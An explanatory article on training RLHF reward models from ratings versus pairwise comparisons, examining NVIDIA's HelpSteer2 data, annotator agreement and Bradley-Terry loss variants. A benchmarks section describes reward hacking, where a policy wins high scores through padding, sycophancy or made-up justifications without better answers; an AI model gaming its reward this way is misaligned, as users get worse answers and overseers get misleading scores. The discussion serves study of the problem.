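# Combining complementary preference datasets to train reward models for RLHF

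## What is a reward model, and what kinds of human judgement does it learn from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People judge a sample of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The language model then trains on these scores. Every answer it tries during training needs a score, and hiring people to judge them all would be too expensive.

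People give these judgements mainly in two ways. They rate a single answer on a fixed scale, or they compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Several organisations have published datasets of ratings or of comparisons. Whether pooling these datasets gives a better reward model depends partly on how training turns each kind of label into a score.

### The RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard three steps, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the language model trains on prompts paired with good answers that people wrote. Next, annotators compare answers that models generate, and a reward model trains on their choices. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers more prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement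 learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the aim of the last step as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's answer and $r$ the score. The second term is a penalty. It measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the score only estimates what people want, and a policy that can go anywhere tends to end up where the estimate is wrong.

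### A language model with a different last layer

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. At each token of a text, such a model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which summarises the text so far. Its output layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, a developer removes the output layer and attaches a linear layer with one output, which reads the hidden state at the end of the answer, where the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer. The linear layer computes a weighted sum,

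$$r(x,y) = \eta^{\top}\phi(x,y),$$

with $\phi$ for the hidden state and $\eta$ for the weights. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model $\phi$ has 8,192 entries. Training normally changes the whole network along with $\eta$, so the hidden state itself comes to carry whatever separates good answers from bad ones.

This design works for both ratings and comparisons. Even when the network learns from comparisons, it scores each answer separately, and only the loss pairs the answers. This makes it technically easy to train one network on both kinds of label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, used the same base model and the same kind of linear layer for ratings and for comparisons, and changed the training loss. Its rating models could also have five outputs, one for each quality that annotators rated.

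### One example of each label

HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, contains helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. Suppose a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and gets the answer 8 pm. The correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving. An annotator would presumably rate the answer 0 without needing to compare it with another.

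The guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their annotators include an example comparison of two answers. The prompt is to list four things that can increase the emission of oxygen, using lower-case letters starting from d. One answer lists planting trees, growing algae and two similar measures under the letters d to g. The other uses capital letters and recommends physical exercise, which consumes oxygen. The guidelines rate the first answer "much better", the top of a three-step scale of preference strength that some training losses also use.

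A comparison is relative, and Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative. If the annotators in the Singapore case had also seen the answer 10 pm, a forced choice would have made them pick one of two wrong answers. The NVIDIA guidelines use this pair to illustrate the option "Neither response is valid", which lets annotators decline to choose. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings only as supplementary information, if at all.

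### The Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons

The usual way to train on comparisons goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. A network's output can be negative, so the next move is to write $p = e^{r}$, which lets the score $r$ take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives

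$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%.

Training then searches for the network weights under which the annotators' actual choices are most probable. For independent comparisons the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. Each pair, with a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, contributes

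$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry (BT) loss. It is about 0.05 when the reward model scores the preferred response 3 points above the other, and 0.31 when the gap is 1 point. If the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, the loss is 1.31 for a 1-point gap and 3.05 for a 3-point gap. Training therefore changes the weights mostly in response to pairs that the model currently misjudges.

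Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves every probability and loss unchanged, because $(r_A+c)-(r_B+c) = r_A-r_B$. The constant could even differ between prompts, since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, but the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt are meaningful, since doubling all the scores would change the probabilities. If an answer to one prompt scores 2 and an answer to another scores 1, that is no evidence, under this loss, that the first answer is better.

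For example, the best BT model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored the answers in one benchmark between −33.5 and 2.7, and an answer with a score of −15 was about equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

### Squared error for ratings

A regression reward model learns to predict the rating itself. If an annotator gave answer $y$ the rating $s$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 .$$

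Adding a constant is no longer free. Write $e_i$ for the model's error on rating $i$ and $\bar e$ for the average error. After a shift of $c$ the mean loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i+c)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 + 2c\,\bar e + c^2 ,$$

which has a single minimum, at $c=-\bar e$. Once the average error is zero, any further shift raises the loss by $c^2$. Stretching the scores costs something too: a model that predicts 2 and 6 for answers with ratings of 1 and 3 has the order right and still pays for both. The labels fix the zero point and the unit.

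Wang and colleagues accordingly found that their regression models' scores typically stayed between 0 and 4 and kept the meaning of the annotators' scale. A developer can use such a model to discard training examples below some absolute standard, whereas a BT model can only be used to keep the best of several answers to the same prompt.

### Benchmarks and reward hacking

Researchers mostly test reward models on prompts where the better answer is already known, by checking whether the model scores that answer higher. Four benchmarks appear repeatedly in papers on combining datasets.

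- RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat cases, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. Guessing gives 50%.
- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mostly asks the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four, so that guessing gives 25%. Its 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users, cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.
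- RM-Bench, which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built from pairs with subtle errors, measures whether a reward model notices a small mistake and resists the pull of style. It has a "hard" setting where the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting than the right one.
- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, consists of 350 pairs of one objectively correct and one objectively incorrect answer, in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

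All four benchmarks mainly test whether a reward model ranks responses in the right order. A regression model therefore gets almost no credit for the fixed meaning of its scores, which matters when comparing it with a Bradley-Terry (BT) model that scores higher. The benchmarks also have other flaws, especially RewardBench.

A reward model that judges a fixed set of answers accurately can still train a policy badly, because the policy produces new answers and learns to favour those that score well. This can lead to reward hacking, where the policy gets high scores without giving better answers. In an example from the RM-Bench paper, a public reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. A policy trained on those scores would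 gain more from padding its answer than from getting the physics right.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists verbosity among the common symptoms of reward hacking, along with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up justifications. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which continued training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the policy's score under a stronger reward model used as the ground truth.

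### Public datasets rarely hold both labels

Anyone who wants to know which form of label is better, or whether the two together beat either alone, soon runs into a problem with the data. These are some of the best-known general-purpose datasets:

| Dataset | Form of label | Source of labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Comparisons | People | Over 160,000 pairs |
| Open Assistant | Ratings, 5 points | People | Over 10,000 conversation trees |
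| UltraFeedback | Ratings, 10 points | GPT-4 | 64,000 prompts, 4 answers each |
| HelpSteer | Ratings, 5 points | People, 1 per answer | 10,000 prompts, 4 answers each |
| HelpSteer2 | Ratings, 5 points | People, 3 to 5 per answer | 10,000 prompts, 2 answers each |

Suppose a researcher trains a BT model on HH-RLHF and a regression model on HelpSteer2, and the regression model scores higher. Ratings might be the better kind of label, or the higher score might come from differences in the prompts, answers, annotators or quality control. These other differences can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues cite earlier NVIDIA experiments in which Llama-3-70B models were trained on several of these datasets and tested on the hard chat category of RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer scored no higher than 60%, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. Both datasets contain ratings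 of the same five qualities, so the form of the label cannot explain the gap.

One workaround is to derive the missing label from the existing one. Developers have turned UltraFeedback's ratings into comparisons by treating the answer with the highest average rating as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser. Both labels then cover the same text, but the comparisons contain only information already in the ratings, and an annotator who looks at two answers side by side may notice things that separate ratings miss. A fair test needs both labels on the same prompts and answers, with each label collected for its own purpose and to a high standard. *HelpSteer2-Preference* was an attempt to provide such data. Its annotators rated each of two answers and then compared them. Removing ties and strong disagreements left 7,118 usable comparisons.

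### When two datasets complement each other

"Complementary" is a word that authors can attach to almost any pair of datasets, so it needs a definition that a result could contradict. Let $S$ be the benchmark accuracy of the reward model that comes out of training, and let $A$ be whichever of two datasets gives the better model alone. Then $A$ and $B$ are complementary if

$$S(A+B) > S(A) \quad\text{and}\quad S(A+B) > S(A+A'),$$

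where $A'$ is a control: about as much extra data and extra training as $B$ brings, without the information that is supposed to be special to $B$.

A reward model trained on combined data can score lower than one trained on only part of that data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained one reward model on its full set of about 40,000 comparisons and another on only the multilingual comparisons, which make up about a fifth of the set. The model trained on the full set scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, and the one trained on the multilingual part scored 82.4%.

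The control matters because more data often helps regardless of what it contains, and because extra training can itself help or hurt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a second pass over the comparisons led to overfitting, while Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can improve a reward model.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also includes such a control. A regression model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. Further training on the annotators' comparisons raised the score to 93.7, while further training on comparisons derived from the ratings instead gave 92.9. This suggests that the gain came from the annotators' comparisons rather than from the additional training alone. However, based on the number of prompts in each RewardBench category, each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so a difference of 0.8 between two single training runs is only suggestive.

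## Do ratings and comparisons of the same answers carry different information?

A comparison of two answers can disagree with their ratings for several reasons. Annotators may care about different things when they see the answers side by side. A five-point scale may be too coarse to register a small difference. Or annotators may be inconsistent, and would disagree with themselves if they rated the same answers twice. Disagreement that comes only from inconsistency gives a reward model nothing new to learn. Averaging two noisy labels still helps, but having more people rate the answers would help too, so this gain would not make the datasets complementary.

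### How NVIDIA collected both labels

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, took over 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. They threw away ChatGPT's answers and obtained two new ones per prompt, always from two different sources. Most came from NVIDIA's own models, some from the open model Mixtral, and people wrote about 6%. Around 1,000 annotators in the United States, working through the contractor Scale AI, rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

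- Helpfulness, which serves as the overall quality rating.
- Correctness, which includes completeness.
- Coherence, meaning clarity and freedom from contradiction and repetition.
- Complexity, from words a child would know to expert language.
- Verbosity, from terse to long-winded.

The five ratings provide fewer than five separate pieces of information. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, and coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room to tell answers apart. But verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06).

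The ratings in HelpSteer2 are already partly comparative, because each annotator rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other. NVIDIA chose this procedure because its early analysis suggested that it gave better calibrated scores. An annotator who thinks one answer is much better will leave a clear gap between the two scores. At least three annotators rated each answer, and two more rated it if their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, for an average of 3.41 annotators per answer.

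The annotators then compared the two answers they had just rated and could call either one slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues coded these choices from −3 to 3, without a zero, with negative numbers favouring the first answer. They left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal judgements and make annotators look for small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by selecting "Neither response is valid".

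The instructions for the two tasks also differed. In a comparison, annotators had to put instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They could choose "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ in instruction-following or correctness, and if everything else was equal, they had to prefer the shorter answer. Formatting is not one of the five rated attributes. So even a consistent annotator who followed both sets of instructions could give two answers the same helpfulness rating and still prefer one.

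### From raw choices to 7,118 pairs

Three to five annotators compared each pair, although skipped tasks and "neither" votes left under 10% of pairs with fewer than three usable choices. NVIDIA reduced the choices to one label as follows:

1. Keep the three choices closest to one another.
2. Average them and round to the nearest whole number.
3. Drop the pair if the three choices span more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of pairs.
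4. Drop the pair if the rounded average is 0. This applied to 22% of the pairs still left.

If four annotators choose −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three choices are −1, 2 and 3. These span 4 points, so the third step removes the pair. Without that step, their average of 4/3 would round to 1, meaning the second answer is "slightly better", even though the annotators split two against two and none chose 1. Choices of −1, −1 and 1 span only 2 points and pass the third step, but their average of −1/3 rounds to 0, so the fourth step removes the pair.

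Under these rules, a pair with three usable choices is kept exactly when its three closest annotators all preferred the same answer. The scale has no zero, so three choices within 2 points of each other can favour different answers only if each is −1 or 1, and then their average rounds to 0, which excludes the pair. Annotators could not report a tie, so an average of 0 does not mean that any of them saw one. From HelpSteer2's 10,681 prompts, 7,118 pairs (about two thirds) remained, with 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

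Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator chose $i$ and another chose $j$ for the same item, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen if they chose independently with the same overall frequencies. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because of the square, a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

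Annotator agreement on the raw comparisons had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three closest choices for each comparison and dropping comparisons where the choices were widely spread raised it to 0.843. Also dropping comparisons scored zero raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues take this final value as a sign of good reliability and note that it exceeds the 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings.

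But keeping only cases where annotators agree raises measured agreement by construction, and here the effect is very large. Suppose three annotators pick at random among the six options, without reading the answers, and we keep only the cases where all three favour the same answer. Two choices within such a case can differ only in strength, so their squared difference averages 4/3, compared with 28/3 for two choices drawn independently from all six options. Kappa is then 1 − (4/3)/(28/3), or about 0.86.

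However, random annotators could not easily match the share of pairs that survived. Three of them would favour the same answer only a quarter of the time, compared with two thirds in NVIDIA's data. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because some pairs had a fourth or fifth annotator, which makes agreement easier to find. The raw 0.489 is the better guide to how well people agreed. It is close to the 0.465 that the *HelpSteer2* paper gives for helpfulness ratings in the initial collection, before NVIDIA clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings. On these figures, comparisons are not obviously easier to agree on than ratings.

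### How far the two labels overlap

The correlation between the overall preference and the gap in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. Of the strongest preferences, 93.4% coincided with a helpfulness gap of 3 or 4 points, and 58% of slight preferences coincided with a gap of 1. Both kinds of label also favoured the second answer. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and they rated the second more helpful in 39.3% and the first in 33.9%. Stronger models may have happened to write more of the second answers, or people may favour what they read last. If the cause is a bias, adding the comparisons to the ratings will not correct it.

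The 0.90 is probably higher than two independent sets of labels would give. The same person rated the answers and then compared them in one task, and someone who has just given one answer a 3 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2.

The main evidence that ratings and comparisons carry different information comes from pairs of answers with equal helpfulness ratings. In 45.5% of these pairs, the annotators still showed a consistent preference for one answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can separate answers that get the same score on a five-point scale.

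Chance alone would produce some of that 45.5%. If two answers were equally good and three annotators each chose at random between "slightly better" for one and "slightly better" for the other, all three would agree a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always agree, and the cleaning keeps the closest three, so every such pair would show a "consistent" preference. If a fifth of the equally rated pairs had five annotators and the rest had three, which would roughly match HelpSteer2's average of 3.41, random choices would produce a consistent preference in about 40% of them. This is a rough estimate because NVIDIA did not publish the actual mix for these pairs, but it suggests that chance could account for most of the 45.5%. The rule about shorter answers would also produce agreement that has little to do with quality.

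Some of the preferences are surely real, since formatting can differ between two equally helpful answers, but we can't tell how many from the percentage alone. Conversely, 7.4% of samples had no overall preference despite a helpfulness gap of at least 1 point, which Wang and colleagues attribute to disagreement among annotators.

### When different people rate and compare

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had separate groups of people rate and compare the same answers. The answers were 500 pairs from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Thirteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated the 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the pairs and could answer "equal" but were asked to do so sparingly. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combines three of their judgments. The researchers then treated the higher-rated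 answer in each pair as the winner and checked these implied comparisons against the direct ones.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The labels from ratings and rankings matched in 40.6% of pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rated and ranked the answers in 42,000 pairs, its labels matched in 42%. The paper's main finding is therefore that ratings and rankings disagree about 60% of the time.

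Most of that disagreement comes from ties. Exactly one of the two labels was a tie in 45.0% of the human pairs, while the labels had opposite winners in only 14.2%. When neither label was a tie, the two agreed about two-thirds of the time.

Ordinary disagreement between people could account for most of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues measured how well people agree when they all do comparisons by checking the fourth worker against the majority of the other three, with half a point if only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 40.6 plus half of 45.0, or 63.1%, so the ratings predict the comparisons about as well as one comparing worker predicts three others. The 62.7% benchmark is a little lenient, because one worker is noisier than a group of three, and two groups of three doing the same task would presumably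 agree more often.

Ratings and comparisons also disagree more often when the two answers are close. The ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when the higher-rated answer won the comparison, and by 1.28 when it lost. The workers who compared the answers agreed with each other less on the pairs where the higher-rated answer lost.

In a further test, annotators saw both answers at once and rated each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different winner from the separate ratings. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to people noticing different qualities when they see two answers together. Inconsistent rating by the annotators would explain it just as well, and the paper does not report a second round of separate ratings, which would be needed to rule this out.

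Annotators' written explanations for a batch of 50 pairs include cases where ratings and comparisons seem to disagree for reasons other than noise. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, 15 to 30 words long, using the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three workers comparing the answers preferred the longer one, one of them because it "manages to make a riddle out of it". The raters gave it 2 out of 7, largely for breaking the rules, and gave the shorter answer 4. Raters can judge an answer only against the instruction, while workers comparing answers can also judge it against the other answer. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with denser answers doing better in ratings and accuracy mattering more in comparisons, so the direction of any general effect is unclear.

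### The same dispute in survey research

Social scientists were debating ratings and rankings as ways to measure people's values decades earlier. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) used an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, an undated paper on the same experiment, the survey randomly assigned people either to rank 13 qualities of a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity, or to rate the importance of each. The analysis covers 655 parents who ranked the qualities and 318 who rated them.

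On average, parents who ranked the qualities and parents who rated them put them in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966 and honesty at the top of both lists. The two methods gave different pictures of how individual parents varied. In the rankings, parents fell along a single line from self-direction (good judgement, curiosity) to conformity (obedience, manners). In the ratings, these were two factors with a positive correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. This difference is partly arithmetic, because moving one quality up a ranking pushes another down, while a rater can call every quality very important. But education, occupation, income, race and religion also explained more of the variation in self-direction versus conformity among parents who ranked (44%) than among those who rated (27%).

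A follow-up by the same two researchers makes it doubtful that the 1985 article shows what Wang and colleagues cite it for, that ratings and rankings capture different but complementary aspects of preference. In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) suspected that some people avoid hard choices by rating every quality as equally desirable. Once they removed those respondents, the results from ratings resembled the usual results from rankings. In that case, ratings differed from rankings because some people had put less information into them, not because ratings contained a different kind of information.

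Wang and colleagues also cite McCarty and Shrum (2000) for the finding that forced choices separate items more clearly and produce fewer extreme scores. In those experiments, people who picked their most and least important values before rating the list spread their ratings more widely than people who only rated. Their ratings were also more strongly related to other variables. NVIDIA might therefore have got better ratings by asking for the comparison first.

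Survey researchers do not all agree on whether ratings or rankings are more valid. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) presents evidence in favor of ratings. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* tests a hybrid, comparisons that also record the strength of each preference, much like NVIDIA's, as a remedy for ratings that bunch together.

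Bunching affects ratings of model answers. About 80% of the Alpaca answers in *Peering Through Preferences* scored above the midpoint of the scale, and 40.8% of the human-rated pairs were tied. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings are better spread, with a mean of 2.87 out of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.27, so comparisons probably add less there than they would to more bunched ratings.

### Information or noise?

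If ratings and comparisons differed only by random error, reward models trained on them would give the highest scores to the same answers, and it would not matter whether the final evaluation used ratings or comparisons. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, they used each model to select the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the selected answers against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

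When people compared the answers directly, answers picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, those picked by the rating-trained model won 39.2%, and a random Alpaca answer won 33.9%. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained model did slightly better, improving on Alpaca by 5.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

The two reward models had been trained with different losses, which might have explained the pattern. So the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained two smaller models with the same loss. The model trained on direct comparisons had the higher win rate when answers were evaluated by comparison (47.3% to 45%), and the one trained on converted ratings had the higher win rate when they were evaluated by rating (46% to 42%). With 553 instructions, each win rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so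 neither gap is convincing alone. But random error would not keep producing the same pattern, which also appeared with a different way of training the language model and with both human and AI judges.

This is the best evidence that the form of a judgement has a lasting effect on what a reward model learns, at least when GPT-3.5-Turbo supplies the labels. However, that effect could be a bias. For instance, a rule that ties go to the shorter answer would teach a reward model a consistent pattern without making it better at assessing quality.

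It is less clear whether the ratings and comparisons in HelpSteer2 carry different information. The labels overlap heavily, and the comparisons add information mostly about close pairs, where chance agreement is also hardest to rule out. New annotators could test this directly by comparing the equally rated pairs again. If the original preferences reflected real differences, they should prefer the same answers.

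## Which training loss makes best use of preference strength?

The annotators who compared HelpSteer2's answers also recorded how much better the preferred one was. The ordinary BT loss ignores that label, so a pair with one correct and one wrong answer counts as much as a pair where both are correct and one has tidier formatting. According to Lambert's textbook, most developers reduce strength labels to a winner and a loser. Developers who want to use the strength labels have mostly changed the loss, and the two best-known changes work differently.

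### Three losses and their gradients

Write $d = r_w - r_l$ for the gap between the score of the preferred answer and that of the other one, and $m$ for preference strength, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Regular}} = -\log\sigma(d), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(d).$$

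Margin BT comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open language models. Wang and colleagues introduced Scaled BT in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

The slope of the loss determines how hard a pair pulls on the network's weights. Since the derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $1-\sigma(u) = \sigma(-u)$, the slopes with respect to $d$ have the sizes

$$\sigma(-d), \qquad \sigma(m-d), \qquad m\,\sigma(-d).$$

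All three slopes are negative, so a step on any pair widens the gap in favour of the preferred answer. The losses differ only in how hard they push. For a pair that annotators labelled "much better" ($m=3$), the sizes are:

| Loss | $d=-3$ | $d=-1$ | $d=1$ | $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular BT | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin BT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled BT | 2.86 | 2.19 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

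This table is better read along the rows than down the columns, because Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels any constant factor in the loss. Scaled BT's larger numbers therefore don't by themselves mean faster learning. The relative gradient that each loss gives to different pairs matters more. Under both Scaled BT and regular BT, a strong pair in the wrong order by 1 point gets about 15 times the gradient of a strong pair in the right order by 3 points. Under Margin BT the ratio is only 2, so a large part of the gradient comes from pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A gap of 3 points means 95% confidence under the ordinary BT model, but for a "much better" pair Margin BT treats it as 50% and keeps training the model to widen the gap.

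The two variants also differ in where strength has an effect. When the model ranks a pair badly wrong, at $d=-3$, Margin BT pushes a "slightly better" pair with a force of 0.98 and a "much better" pair with a force of 1.00, so strength makes almost no difference. It starts to matter once the model ranks the pair correctly. Scaled BT gives a "much better" pair three times the force of a "slightly better" pair at every gap, as if the dataset contained the "much better" pair three times.

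Wang and colleagues note that Margin BT gives a loss of 2.13 to a "much better" pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 1, and they worry that this could make the model "optimize away from the correct predictions". That can't happen on the pair itself, because the gradient always pushes the gap wider. Any harm would have to come through the shared weights, if widening the gap on correctly ranked pairs worsens the model's predictions on others.

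HelpSteer2-Preference also expects Scaled BT to cope better with annotation errors, because people make fewer mistakes about large differences than about small ones. That seems reasonable, but Scaled BT also gives the least weight to close pairs, where comparisons have the most to add to ratings. Going by the published distribution of preferences in HelpSteer2, slight preferences make up about 43% of the usable pairs but carry only about 24% of the weight under Scaled BT.

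Developers choose the sizes of the margins and weights. *Llama 2* compares margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four levels of preference with margins a third as large. The larger margins gave 80.7% accuracy on "significantly better" pairs, compared with 80.4% for the smaller ones, and 54.3% on the closest pairs, compared with 55.0%. Average accuracy was almost the same (62.9% and 63.0%). The larger margins also pushed scores further towards two extremes, as expected from the slopes. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the improvement shrank with scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that the INF-ORM reward model was trained using Scaled BT with weights of 1, 3 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

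### Regression and BT on the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* tested the three losses on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with the regression models from the same study for comparison. Each model started from the same language model and learned from labels on the same pool of prompts and answers. These are the RewardBench scores:

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
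| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regular BT | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin BT | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled BT | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Scaled BT beat the other two BT losses by 1.2 points and came within 0.3 points of the best regression model. It was also the best of the three when training started from a regression model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the label matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

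This helps explain why the argument over ratings and comparisons has lasted so long. Ratings include preference strength automatically, since a 4 and a 1 are further apart than a 4 and a 3, and squared error uses that difference. A developer who compared regression with Regular BT on these data would have seen a 1.5-point advantage for ratings, most of which disappears when the BT model is also trained on the strength labels.

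Extra labels don't necessarily make a reward model better. The five-attribute model scored 0.6 lower on RewardBench than the helpfulness model, even though it had four more ratings per answer and the researchers searched for the weighting of its five outputs that scored best on RewardBench.

The regression and BT models were trained on data from the same source but in different amounts, which if anything favours regression. The regression models were trained on roughly 20,000 rated answers, twice each, while the BT models were trained on the 6,766 pairs left after cleaning, or about 13,500 answers, once each.

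A bigger problem is that the researchers selected models on the test benchmark. For each loss, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run on RewardBench, and reported the highest of about a dozen scores. Each score has a sampling error of about half a point, so the 0.3-point difference between Scaled BT and regression is not meaningful, and the 1.2-point difference between Scaled and Regular BT is encouraging but far from conclusive. The category scores are also a reason for caution. Margin BT was 4.1 points better than Regular BT on safety and 3.1 points worse on reasoning, which there is no reason to expect from the two formulas.

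### Does Scaled BT win elsewhere?

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, repeated the contest between Margin and Scaled BT on three smaller models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's later and larger set of comparisons. Subtracting Margin BT's score from Scaled BT's gives these differences, in percentage points:

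| Training data and base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B | −4.5 | −3.6 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral-7B | +5.1 | +2.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr-7B | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral-7B | +2.9 | −3.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr-7B | +2.3 | −0.2 |

Scaled BT wins five of six comparisons on RewardBench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, but loses four of six on RM-Bench. On HelpSteer2, changing the base model alone shifts the RewardBench difference by almost 10 points, so a 1.2-point lead on one 70-billion-parameter model looks small. However, these runs made eight passes over the data, so some of the variation may come from overfitting.

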